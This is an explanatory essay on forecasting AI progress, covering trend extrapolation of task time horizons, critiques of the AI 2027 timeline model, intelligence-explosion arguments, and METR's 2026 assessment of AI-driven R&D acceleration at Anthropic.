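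Computing power and the number of papers published don't measure AI's effects on the world. Several of the questions about computing power concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers published over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Economic questions, such as those about the market value of technology companies, came closest to measuring real effects. Forecasters overestimated these economic figures only slightly, by an amount that chance could explain.

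The results for 2025 fit the pattern even less well. The forecasters in Epoch AI's survey were roughly right about benchmarks and far too low on revenue. *AI 2027* was too optimistic about the software benchmark and slightly too pessimistic about revenue. People have consistently overestimated how soon AI would replace workers or alarm the public, but have underestimated how much customers would pay for it. Both are "effects in the world", so one rule cannot describe predictions about such effects.

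General forecasters with no special interest in AI greatly underestimated progress, while people who already expected fast progress were about right or overestimated it. Part of the apparent change between 2022 and 2025 may therefore come from comparing different groups. Some of it probably reflects learning, since forecasters in 2025 had seen the surprises of the previous three years.

The evidence that forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks is also weaker than the number of misses suggests, because the four AI results in the 2022 tournament all depended on how fast language models would improve. If the models improved faster than expected, all four forecasts would be too low. The superforecasters gave the results an average probability of 9.7%, so the results look more like one surprise with about a one-in-ten chance than four separate surprises.

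Record scores also can't fall, so when the record on MATH was 6.9% and the forecast was 12.7%, the forecast could be at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. Most benchmarks start with this imbalance because researchers like to build ones that current systems fail. Even forecasters with no bias would therefore make their largest errors by underestimating progress.

Selection can just as easily create the opposite impression. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 23 people whose deadlines for AI passed unmet, and all but one had been too optimistic. The way the list was chosen almost guarantees this, because a prediction that comes true ten years early doesn't miss its deadline. A list of things people wrongly said AI would never do would include only predictions that were too pessimistic. Taylor's sample has a milder version of the same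 problem. Nine of the ten predictions about 2025 that she marks as false or mostly false were too optimistic about AI, but as she points out, people who make striking claims about next year usually expect a lot to happen.

Hindsight affects the grading of vague predictions. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of new AI proofs, the author thought the prediction had clearly failed, but on a second look found the question more ambiguous. The author's forecast of the year-end time horizon was easier to grade, and it already looked too low in March.

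Even numerical scores can be disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems predict events. In one of its surveys, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several models were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagreed in *Not So Fast*, arguing that the human scores date from 2024 and that AI had not matched its forecasters in a small sample of its client work. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but a new round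 of human forecasts could settle its complaint about the old scores.

The institute scored participants in the 2022 tournament against two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. This comparison needs no judgement about what anyone meant. Neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat either formula, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and there was weak evidence that the median beat the assumption of no change, but none that it beat the extended trend.

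## How do forecasters turn a trend into a dated forecast?

A trend can be hard to beat as a forecast, but the trend in time horizons alone doesn't give a date for the events people ask about, such as a software company becoming able to do without programmers. Forecasters first have to decide how long a time horizon that would take, and they can't get that from METR's measurements.

Forecasters who start from a trend mostly go through the same six steps, though not always in this order:

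1. Choose a measured quantity that is close to the event.
2. Set a threshold, the level of the quantity that stands for the event.
3. Give a range, with probabilities, for the growth rate and for the threshold.
4. Look for limits that could bend the trend before it reaches the threshold.
5. Compare the result with a reference class, a set of past cases like this one.
6. Combine everything into probabilities for different dates.

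The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) discusses several candidates for the first step. One is revenue, which was about $20 billion a year for the leading AI companies in late 2025. If it kept growing 4.1-fold annually, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Another is computing power, with the human brain's as the threshold. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The project prefers METR's time horizon because it measures what AI systems can do.

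### A worked example

Suppose forecasters want to predict when an AI system could replace every programmer at a leading AI company, and they track the time horizon at 80% success. Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, which corresponds to roughly 4 hours at 80%, so the example starts from 4 hours at the end of March 2026.

Forecasters have chosen very different thresholds. Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland were mainly responsible for the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*. Jurkovic thought a horizon of 1.5 months would be enough, while Lifland thought a horizon of ten years would be needed. The example uses thresholds of 1.5 months, one year and ten years, which are 250, 2,000 and 20,000 hours of working time. Its doubling times of three, four and seven months roughly cover METR's estimates.

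| Doubling time | Threshold of 1.5 months | Threshold of 1 year | Threshold of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | September 2027 | June 2028 | April 2029 |
| 4 months | March 2028 | March 2029 | May 2030 |
| 7 months | September 2029 | June 2031 | May 2033 |

With a four-month doubling time, going from the lowest threshold to the highest moves the date by about two years. With a one-year threshold, going from the shortest doubling time to the longest moves it by three years. The doubling time therefore matters more here, even though it varies by a factor of little more than two and the threshold varies by a factor of 80. But if a forecaster were sure that the doubling time lay between three and four months, it would add only nine months of uncertainty, and the threshold would be the larger source.

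The dates in the table also depend on a constant doubling time. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach one year in April 2028 and ten years less than five months after that. The ten-year date would be 20 months earlier than if every doubling took four months.

A forecaster can turn the table into probabilities by weighting its values. Suppose the low, middle and high values get 25%, 50% and 25%, for both the threshold and the doubling time. If the two are independent, the middle date gets 50% × 50%, or 25%, and each corner gets 25% × 25%, or about 6%. Adding up the cells gives a 31% chance by the end of 2028 and 81% by the end of 2030. Larger models use Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces the nine cells with thousands of random draws. If the forecaster also sees a 25% chance that the trend will stop short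 of all three thresholds, the two figures fall to 23% and 61%, and the median moves from March to September 2029.

The threshold and the doubling time are probably related, though. If horizons rise quickly because companies train their models on tasks much like METR's, a given horizon is weaker evidence that a model can do ordinary work, so the threshold should rise too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, similarly says that if the trend has become steeper, he is less sure what horizon to require in his own estimates.

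### Auditing the limits

The 25% chance that the trend stops is arbitrary in this example. A forecaster can try to improve on it by listing what the growth needs and estimating how much of each will be available. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, did this for computing power. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

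| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 500 to 15,000 times |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | 20–400 million of Nvidia's H100 or equivalent | 5,000 to 300,000 times |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text, or their equivalent in images and sound) | 3,000 to 10 million times |
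| Latency, the delay as signals pass through the model one step after another | | 150,000 to 5 million times |

Epoch AI concluded that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be possible, and that power would run short first. To estimate the power needed, it started from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips drawing 27 megawatts in total. A run in 2030 would be 5,000 times larger than Llama 3.1's. Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient by then, a simpler number format to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. It also expected American data centres to have 30 gigawatts for AI. The largest company might control a third of that and use 80% of its share for one run, or about 8 gigawatts.

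The margin is small, since the largest company would have only 4.8 gigawatts, which is too little, if it controlled just a fifth of the supply. Audits like this also miss limits nobody has thought of, and they cover what companies could do, not what they will pay for. Epoch AI put the necessary investment at hundreds of billions of dollars and left open whether anyone would spend that much.

Newer figures suggest that the supply of AI chips could be another limit. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold and OpenAI's threefold. Such companies' use of computing power can grow faster than the total supply only if they take a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If their use grew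 fourfold a year and the supply 2.5-fold, a share of 25% would reach 100% in about three years. With threefold growth, it would take more than seven years.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers it likely that the main trends will continue to the end of the decade. It says the most credible causes of a slowdown are nervous investors, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy, and that automating AI research could speed up progress. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so another increase as large as the one in the about six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

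In the worked example, suppose the doubling time is four months until the end of 2028 and then lengthens to 14. The horizon reaches one year in October 2029, seven months later than before. It reaches ten years in September 2033, more than three years later than before. A limit that starts to matter in 2029 hardly affects forecasters with a low threshold, so people who disagree about the threshold will also disagree about how much the limits matter. (This assumes that horizons slow down in proportion to training computation. Better software could make the slowdown smaller.)

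### Choosing past cases

Forecasters who take the outside view set the details aside and ask how often similar things have happened. Deciding what counts as similar is difficult, and the choice can make the same prediction look reasonable or foolish. For example, a forecast that AI will replace an AI company's programmers by the end of 2028 is a technology forecast for less than ten years ahead, and about 38% of those in Fye and colleagues' study came true near the predicted date. It is also a forecast that AI will soon take over a skilled occupation, like Hinton's about radiologists, and those have a very poor record.

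The same problem arises with the question of how long a trend will last. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* the rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted already. If we happen to be looking at a trend at a random moment of its life, and it has lasted T years so far, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

T / (T + t)

METR's series begins in 2019, so in 2026 T is about seven years. The trend then has a 70% chance of lasting three more years, long enough to reach the middle date in the worked example, and a 50% chance of lasting seven more.

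Epoch AI compares AI with other technologies during their fastest growth: mobile phones from 1980 to 1987, solar power from 2001 to 2010 and genome sequencing from 2008 to 2015. These periods lasted seven to nine years. If the rapid growth of horizons lasted as long, it would end between 2026 and 2028. But transistor counts doubled about every two years for half a century. We can't tell from these histories which technology AI resembles most.

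One sensible response is to try several reference classes and see how much the answer changes. A forecaster can then average the outside view with the trend. Suppose the trend gives 23% by the end of 2028 and the record of AI replacing occupations suggests 5%. If the forecaster gives the trend twice as much weight, the average is 17%. Choosing the weights also takes judgement.

### Asking experts

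Surveys let forecasters use knowledge that no trend contains, such as what researchers expect from their unpublished methods. But the answers depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, changing the definition of the milestone moved the forecast date by 69 years. Answers also differed greatly depending on whether researchers were given a year and asked for the probability, or given a probability and asked for the year. Someone with a settled opinion would give matching answers. The AI Futures Project suspects that most experts haven't thought much about the matter.

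Employees of AI companies have thought more about when AI could take over programming, but many of them joined because they expected the technology to succeed. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reasonably gives their views a little weight. If none of them believed that AI could take over programming by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do should count slightly in its favour.

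### Why detailed stories persuade

A detailed scenario can reveal steps that a trend leaves out, but it can also make an event seem more likely than it is. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress to estimate the chance of one of two outcomes in the following year. Some were asked about a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The others were asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* such a suspension. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension.

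This can't be right, because every future with both events is also a future with the suspension. In symbols,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They explain that people often judge probability by how well a description fits their picture of the world. The invasion gives a reason for the break in relations, so the longer statement makes a better story.

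People make the same mistake when money is at stake. In another experiment, students could win $25 if a sequence they chose appeared somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. About 65% chose the longer one, perhaps because it had more green in it, although it can't appear unless the shorter one does too. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the prize removes any doubt about what the students understood by "probability", since they only had to pick the sequence more likely to win.

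The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that asking about frequencies instead of probabilities can make such errors disappear, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found a large effect of this kind. When they asked what percentage of people in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked for the number of people out of 100 instead, only 25% did.

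Readers of an AI scenario can do the same by imagining 100 futures and counting how many contain the first event, then how many of those contain the second. Writing a scenario can also correct the opposite error of thinking an event is nearly impossible only because you have never worked out how it could happen.

### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* timelines

The forecast published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 shows how much can depend on one assumption. It predicted the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do everything a leading company's best programmers do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended METR's trend to a threshold the forecaster chose. The forecasters gave about 45% probability to a curve whose first doubling took 4.5 months and whose later doublings each took 10% less time than the one before.

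A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the model and its code. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal shows that the time needed for n doublings on this curve is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite 45 months after the start, whatever its initial length. Even if the horizon started at a nanosecond and had to reach a trillion years, the curve would still predict superhuman coders before the end of 2029.

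titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, each with a plausible story behind it. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never. Later measurements have ruled out the two fastest, which had the 80% horizon passing 1.5 months by mid-2026. In addition, the forecasters' preferred method appeared to start by extrapolating scores on a research benchmark, but the code used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the dates in a table in the write-up.

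In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the forecasters argued that if AI systems really had a horizon of a nanosecond, the doubling time would be much longer than 4.5 months, because it depends on how capable the systems already are. Anyone who changes the starting horizon should therefore change the doubling time too. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't show that the curve is right.

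Their main argument for the curve is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if such a system ever arrives, the horizon's growth must at some point be faster than exponential. They also argue that very long projects all need similar skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a system that learns to manage one-year projects may soon manage two-year ones. But their original write-up noted that METR measures how often a system succeeds, not whether it beats people, and success could keep falling as tasks get longer. Even if the argument is correct, it implies only that growth will speed up eventually. Lifland expects the effect to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, whereas the forecast applied it from 15 minutes. *The practical value of flawed models*, another response to titotal, mentions that its author set the probability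 of this curve to about zero when trying out the code, because it looked suspicious.

titotal was plainly right about a different problem. Run backwards, the model implied that in 2022 AI was making research slower than it would have been with no AI at all. The cause was a bug in how the code estimated AI's help to researchers between the present, when it sped up their work 1.1-fold, and the superhuman coder, when it would do so 8.5-fold. At the halfway point the code took the geometric mean of these numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the mean of the *gains*, 0.1 and 7.5, and add 1, which gives 1.87. Fixing this moved the median nine months later. Together with corrections from another critic and a few of the forecasters' own, it moved the median on Lifland's estimates from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

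titotal concludes that nobody should base life decisions on such a model. The forecasters reply that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who decides to go to law school without considering AI is implicitly assuming that AI won't transform the profession for a long time. Both points are reasonable. The model's errors were a good reason to distrust its dates, but they gave no support to the opposite assumption that nothing much will change by 2030.

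### Later in December, sooner in April

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The new one predicts an "automated coder", an AI that can do all of a company's programming without its human programmers. It uses the time horizon in four steps:

1. It relates the time horizon to "effective compute", which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software.
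2. The forecaster chooses the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need.
3. The model works out how much effective compute corresponds to that horizon.
4. It projects when the leading company will have that much, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for help from AI itself.

The model repeats this calculation many times with different values for its assumptions. With Lifland's median values and an accelerating curve, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model predicted one in December 2031.

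| Change in the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before it can do all the programming | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly about how horizons grow | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |

The first change corrected the bug and another mistake. The old model had assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would go on improving twice as fast. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so the benefit shrinks. Slower-than-expected growth in the measured 80% horizon accounted for only about 0.6 of the five years of delay. The rest came mainly from a better understanding of what the old assumptions implied.

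The forecasters then adjusted the results by hand. The new model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, but he settled on mid-2032 to allow for data shortages and for mistakes he hadn't found. Kokotajlo added a year to his own result, although he still felt the milestone could not be more than five years away.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts for the automated coder earlier. Kokotajlo changed his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland changed his from early 2032, which was slightly earlier than his December estimate, to mid-2030. After adding new models and METR's newer set of tasks, they concluded that horizons were doubling faster. Both had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo shortened to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. They also gave some weight to the rapid growth in sales of programming agents.

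Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. No measurement shows that one year is enough. A few months earlier, he had wondered whether the right figure was one month or a hundred years, a range of about ten doublings.

In the worked example, these judgements bring the date forward by 22 months. Going from 4 hours to three years takes 10.6 doublings, so cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 accounts for 16 of those months. Then cutting the threshold from three years to one accounts for the other 6. Opus 4.6 contributed to both changes. It can legitimately count towards both, since a model can be more useful than its measured horizon suggests. But if Kokotajlo was impressed by the same abilities that METR had measured, he counted some of the evidence twice.

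He had said in December that he would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, if good data existed. By August 2026 the project had added this method and one based on revenue. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently doubled programmers' speed, that the speed-up minus 1 would double every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. A 20-fold speed-up is easier to reason about than a horizon in years, but the starting point is less certain. If AI currently makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the forecast becomes 33 months.

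### How far apart are current forecasts?

The first two forecasts in this table date from April 2026, and the AI Futures Project's August update brought its dates only slightly closer.

| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Same | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
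| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Same | 2050 |

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, gives no such date. Its 2026 edition says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate sharply.

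Much of the 22-year range in the table comes from definitions. Metaculus's "weakly general" system must pass a set of tests that includes a school exam and a video game, while its "first general" system must also assemble a complicated model car. Metaculus's dates for the two are four years apart. An automated coder has to do only one job, while the institute's definition covers all office work, including jobs for which AI companies have little training data. Someone could, without contradiction, expect the automated coder in 2028 and the institute's version of general AI in 2045, although Kokotajlo wouldn't, because he expects automated coders to speed up everything that follows.

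Forecast dates also depend on the conditions attached to them. The institute's dates assume that AI of this kind arrives before 2100, which its experts gave an 80% chance. Together, these answers imply a 40% chance by 2050, so the chance would reach 50% only after that year. The AI Futures Project clarified in August that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A government that restricted AI could therefore delay the automated coder by years without proving the forecast wrong.

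Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definition and conditions. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same definition, conditions and model, but their medians are two years apart because they disagree about things such as how quickly horizons are growing. More measurements should bring their forecasts closer. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said he would expect the automated coder sooner if AI companies' revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it only doubled.

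## Is AI speeding up its own development still speculation?

Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecast dates again in November 2026, after METR reported that one AI company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main cause. People have argued since the 1960s that AI would accelerate its own development, but for most of that time nobody had measured the effect.

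### From Good to 2017

In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that a machine better than every person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought somebody would probably build it before 2000.

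In a 1993 talk at a NASA conference, Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if machines of greater than human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good's deadline has passed, and Vinge's window has four years left. Neither man named a quantity that people could track in the meantime.

Computer scientists who dismissed the idea around 2017 had sensible reasons. Kurzweil and others had relied on Moore's law, which describes computer chips and doesn't show that intelligence grows along with them. The most impressive AI systems learned narrow tasks from many examples that people had labelled. None improved itself in the way Good had described, and progress came in irregular bursts. The critics concluded that the argument showed only that superintelligence was logically possible, and they considered it exceedingly unlikely in the foreseeable future.

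The 2017 critics' point about Moore's law is as good now as it was then. Their description of AI systems was accurate at the time, but it went out of date within a few years, as companies trained language models on unlabelled text and then used them to write the code for training the next ones. Critics today have to argue about how much that speeds up AI development.

### When does progress speed itself up?

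Good's argument leaves out how long each step takes. If every machine takes twice as long to design as the one before, the machines keep improving but there is no intelligence explosion. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a more exact version of the argument. It considers AI systems that can do all of an AI company's research and development (R&D), and assumes that the company gets no new computer chips, so only the software improves.

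If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it to do research. But researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work. The outcome depends on r, the number of times the software's capability doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles.

In symbols, if S is the software's capability and R is all the research done so far, S grows in proportion to Rʳ. One doubling of S then requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. The AI also does research twice as fast as it did one doubling earlier. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

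length of a doubling / length of the previous one = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research. The table assumes that the first doubling takes two months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 29 months | 8.9 years |
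| 1 | The same | 2 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3 weeks | 12.6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | Under 3 days | 6.6 months |

Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, would take about a decade if r = 0.7 and about a year if r = 1.2. With r = 1.2, the formula also gives infinitely many doublings in about 18 months. That can't happen, so r would have to fall as the software approached whatever its limits are.

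Nobody can observe r directly, because no AI system does all of a company's research yet. Forethought estimates it by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. One analysis it uses found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Another found that the cost of running a model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months. Forethought estimates that efficiency has doubled every six months, and concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

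The conclusion is fragile because the data are consistent with values of r well above and well below 1. Suppose, for illustration, that total research effort doubled every eight months. If software doubled every six months, r would be 8/6, or 1.33. With the eight-month doubling time for training, r would be exactly 1. The 95% interval for that estimate is 5 to 14 months, which would put r between 0.57 and 1.6.

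Counting researchers also leaves out the computing power they had for experiments, which was far greater in 2023 than in 2012. If some of the improvement in software came from that computing power, researchers alone achieved less than the calculation assumes, and r is lower when the number of chips stays fixed. Efficiency figures create an error in the other direction because they miss improvements that let a model do something entirely new, which Forethought thinks may have mattered more.

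Forethought discusses two obstacles besides diminishing returns. A fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training a new generation of models can take months. Forethought expects both to slow progress but thinks they might not prevent an explosion, because better algorithms also shorten experiments and training runs.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, contains the most detailed evidence on whether any of this has begun. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

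METR had unusual access to Anthropic for an outside organization. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's account at length (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's training had become, figures on computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys, and the amount the company spent on running AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees, but the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR had asked for.

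METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the company would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave different answers, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, explains.

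| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| All the ways METR analysed the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

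The lower figure for all companies could mean that Anthropic has found a faster way to work than other companies, or that its models used to improve more slowly than its rivals' did. If its models had been gaining 10 points a year while the industry's best gained 14, and then began gaining 19, they would be improving at 1.9 times their own earlier rate but only 1.4 times the industry's. Infobae reports that METR lists an unusually low growth rate between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its estimate may be too high.

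A single large jump could also look like faster growth. If scores rose by 10 points a year and one exceptional model added 9 more, that year's gain would be 19, but the next year's would be back to 10. thezvi concedes that Claude Mythos could be explained this way if you look only at released models, but argues that the unreleased ones refute it. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three of these unreleased models between July and October. They make a single jump less likely, but about three months of data can't show that the faster rate will last.

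If the points keep their meaning, gaining them twice as fast should also halve the doubling time of the time horizon, for example from four months to two. METR's public measurements show no such halving, so they don't confirm the assessment. They don't contradict it either, because they cover several companies and leave out Anthropic's unreleased models.

### How much of it was AI?

Anthropic could have sped up for ordinary reasons. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR doubts that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough can explain why the acceleration continued, though any of them could have started it. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025.

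This guess can be used to estimate the speed-up due to AI alone. A total of 1.9 times the old pace is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The same calculation gives 1.24 times if the true total is 1.3, and 2.6 times if the total is 3. The 80% is itself uncertain, so the real range is wider.

Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model gave much larger numbers, saying in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. The employees also said that AI mostly assists people and contributes little entirely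 on its own.

Outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80%. The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching its conclusions. METR did not have to change its conclusions and could disclose that they depended on redacted material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster.

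When Anthropic releases the models, other people will be able to test part of the 1.9 finding by running their own benchmarks, but the 80% finding will remain the opinion of a small group of careful people until somebody publishes the evidence.

### Anthropic's own account

METR (2026) had disputed Anthropic's claims before. In May 2026, it reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and judged that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before it could do all of it. METR still agreed that the risk from models at the time was very low, but for other reasons.

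Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, and the company plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by then. In August it told the public in a report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low but finds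 it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The share also doesn't convert easily into a speed-up. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% as before, the work would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the speed would require Claude to save a lot of time on the work that people still lead, which fits what the employees told METR.

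McCandlish said on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed and where it stood against its safety policy. Part of the answer came on 10 November. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock market listing that day to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

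On 30 November Dario Amodei published a second essay on slowing the industry down. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to build the next one. Amodei wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to soon. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the delay, and that shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news. Anthropic has just sold shares to the public, so it benefits if investors believe its products are improving at record speed. That is a stronger reason to doubt the company's own announcements than to doubt METR, whose staff saw the internal data and had criticised the company six months before.

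### Forecasts for 2027

The strongest reaction came from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All the forecasters now thought it would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all office work would arrive before 2028.

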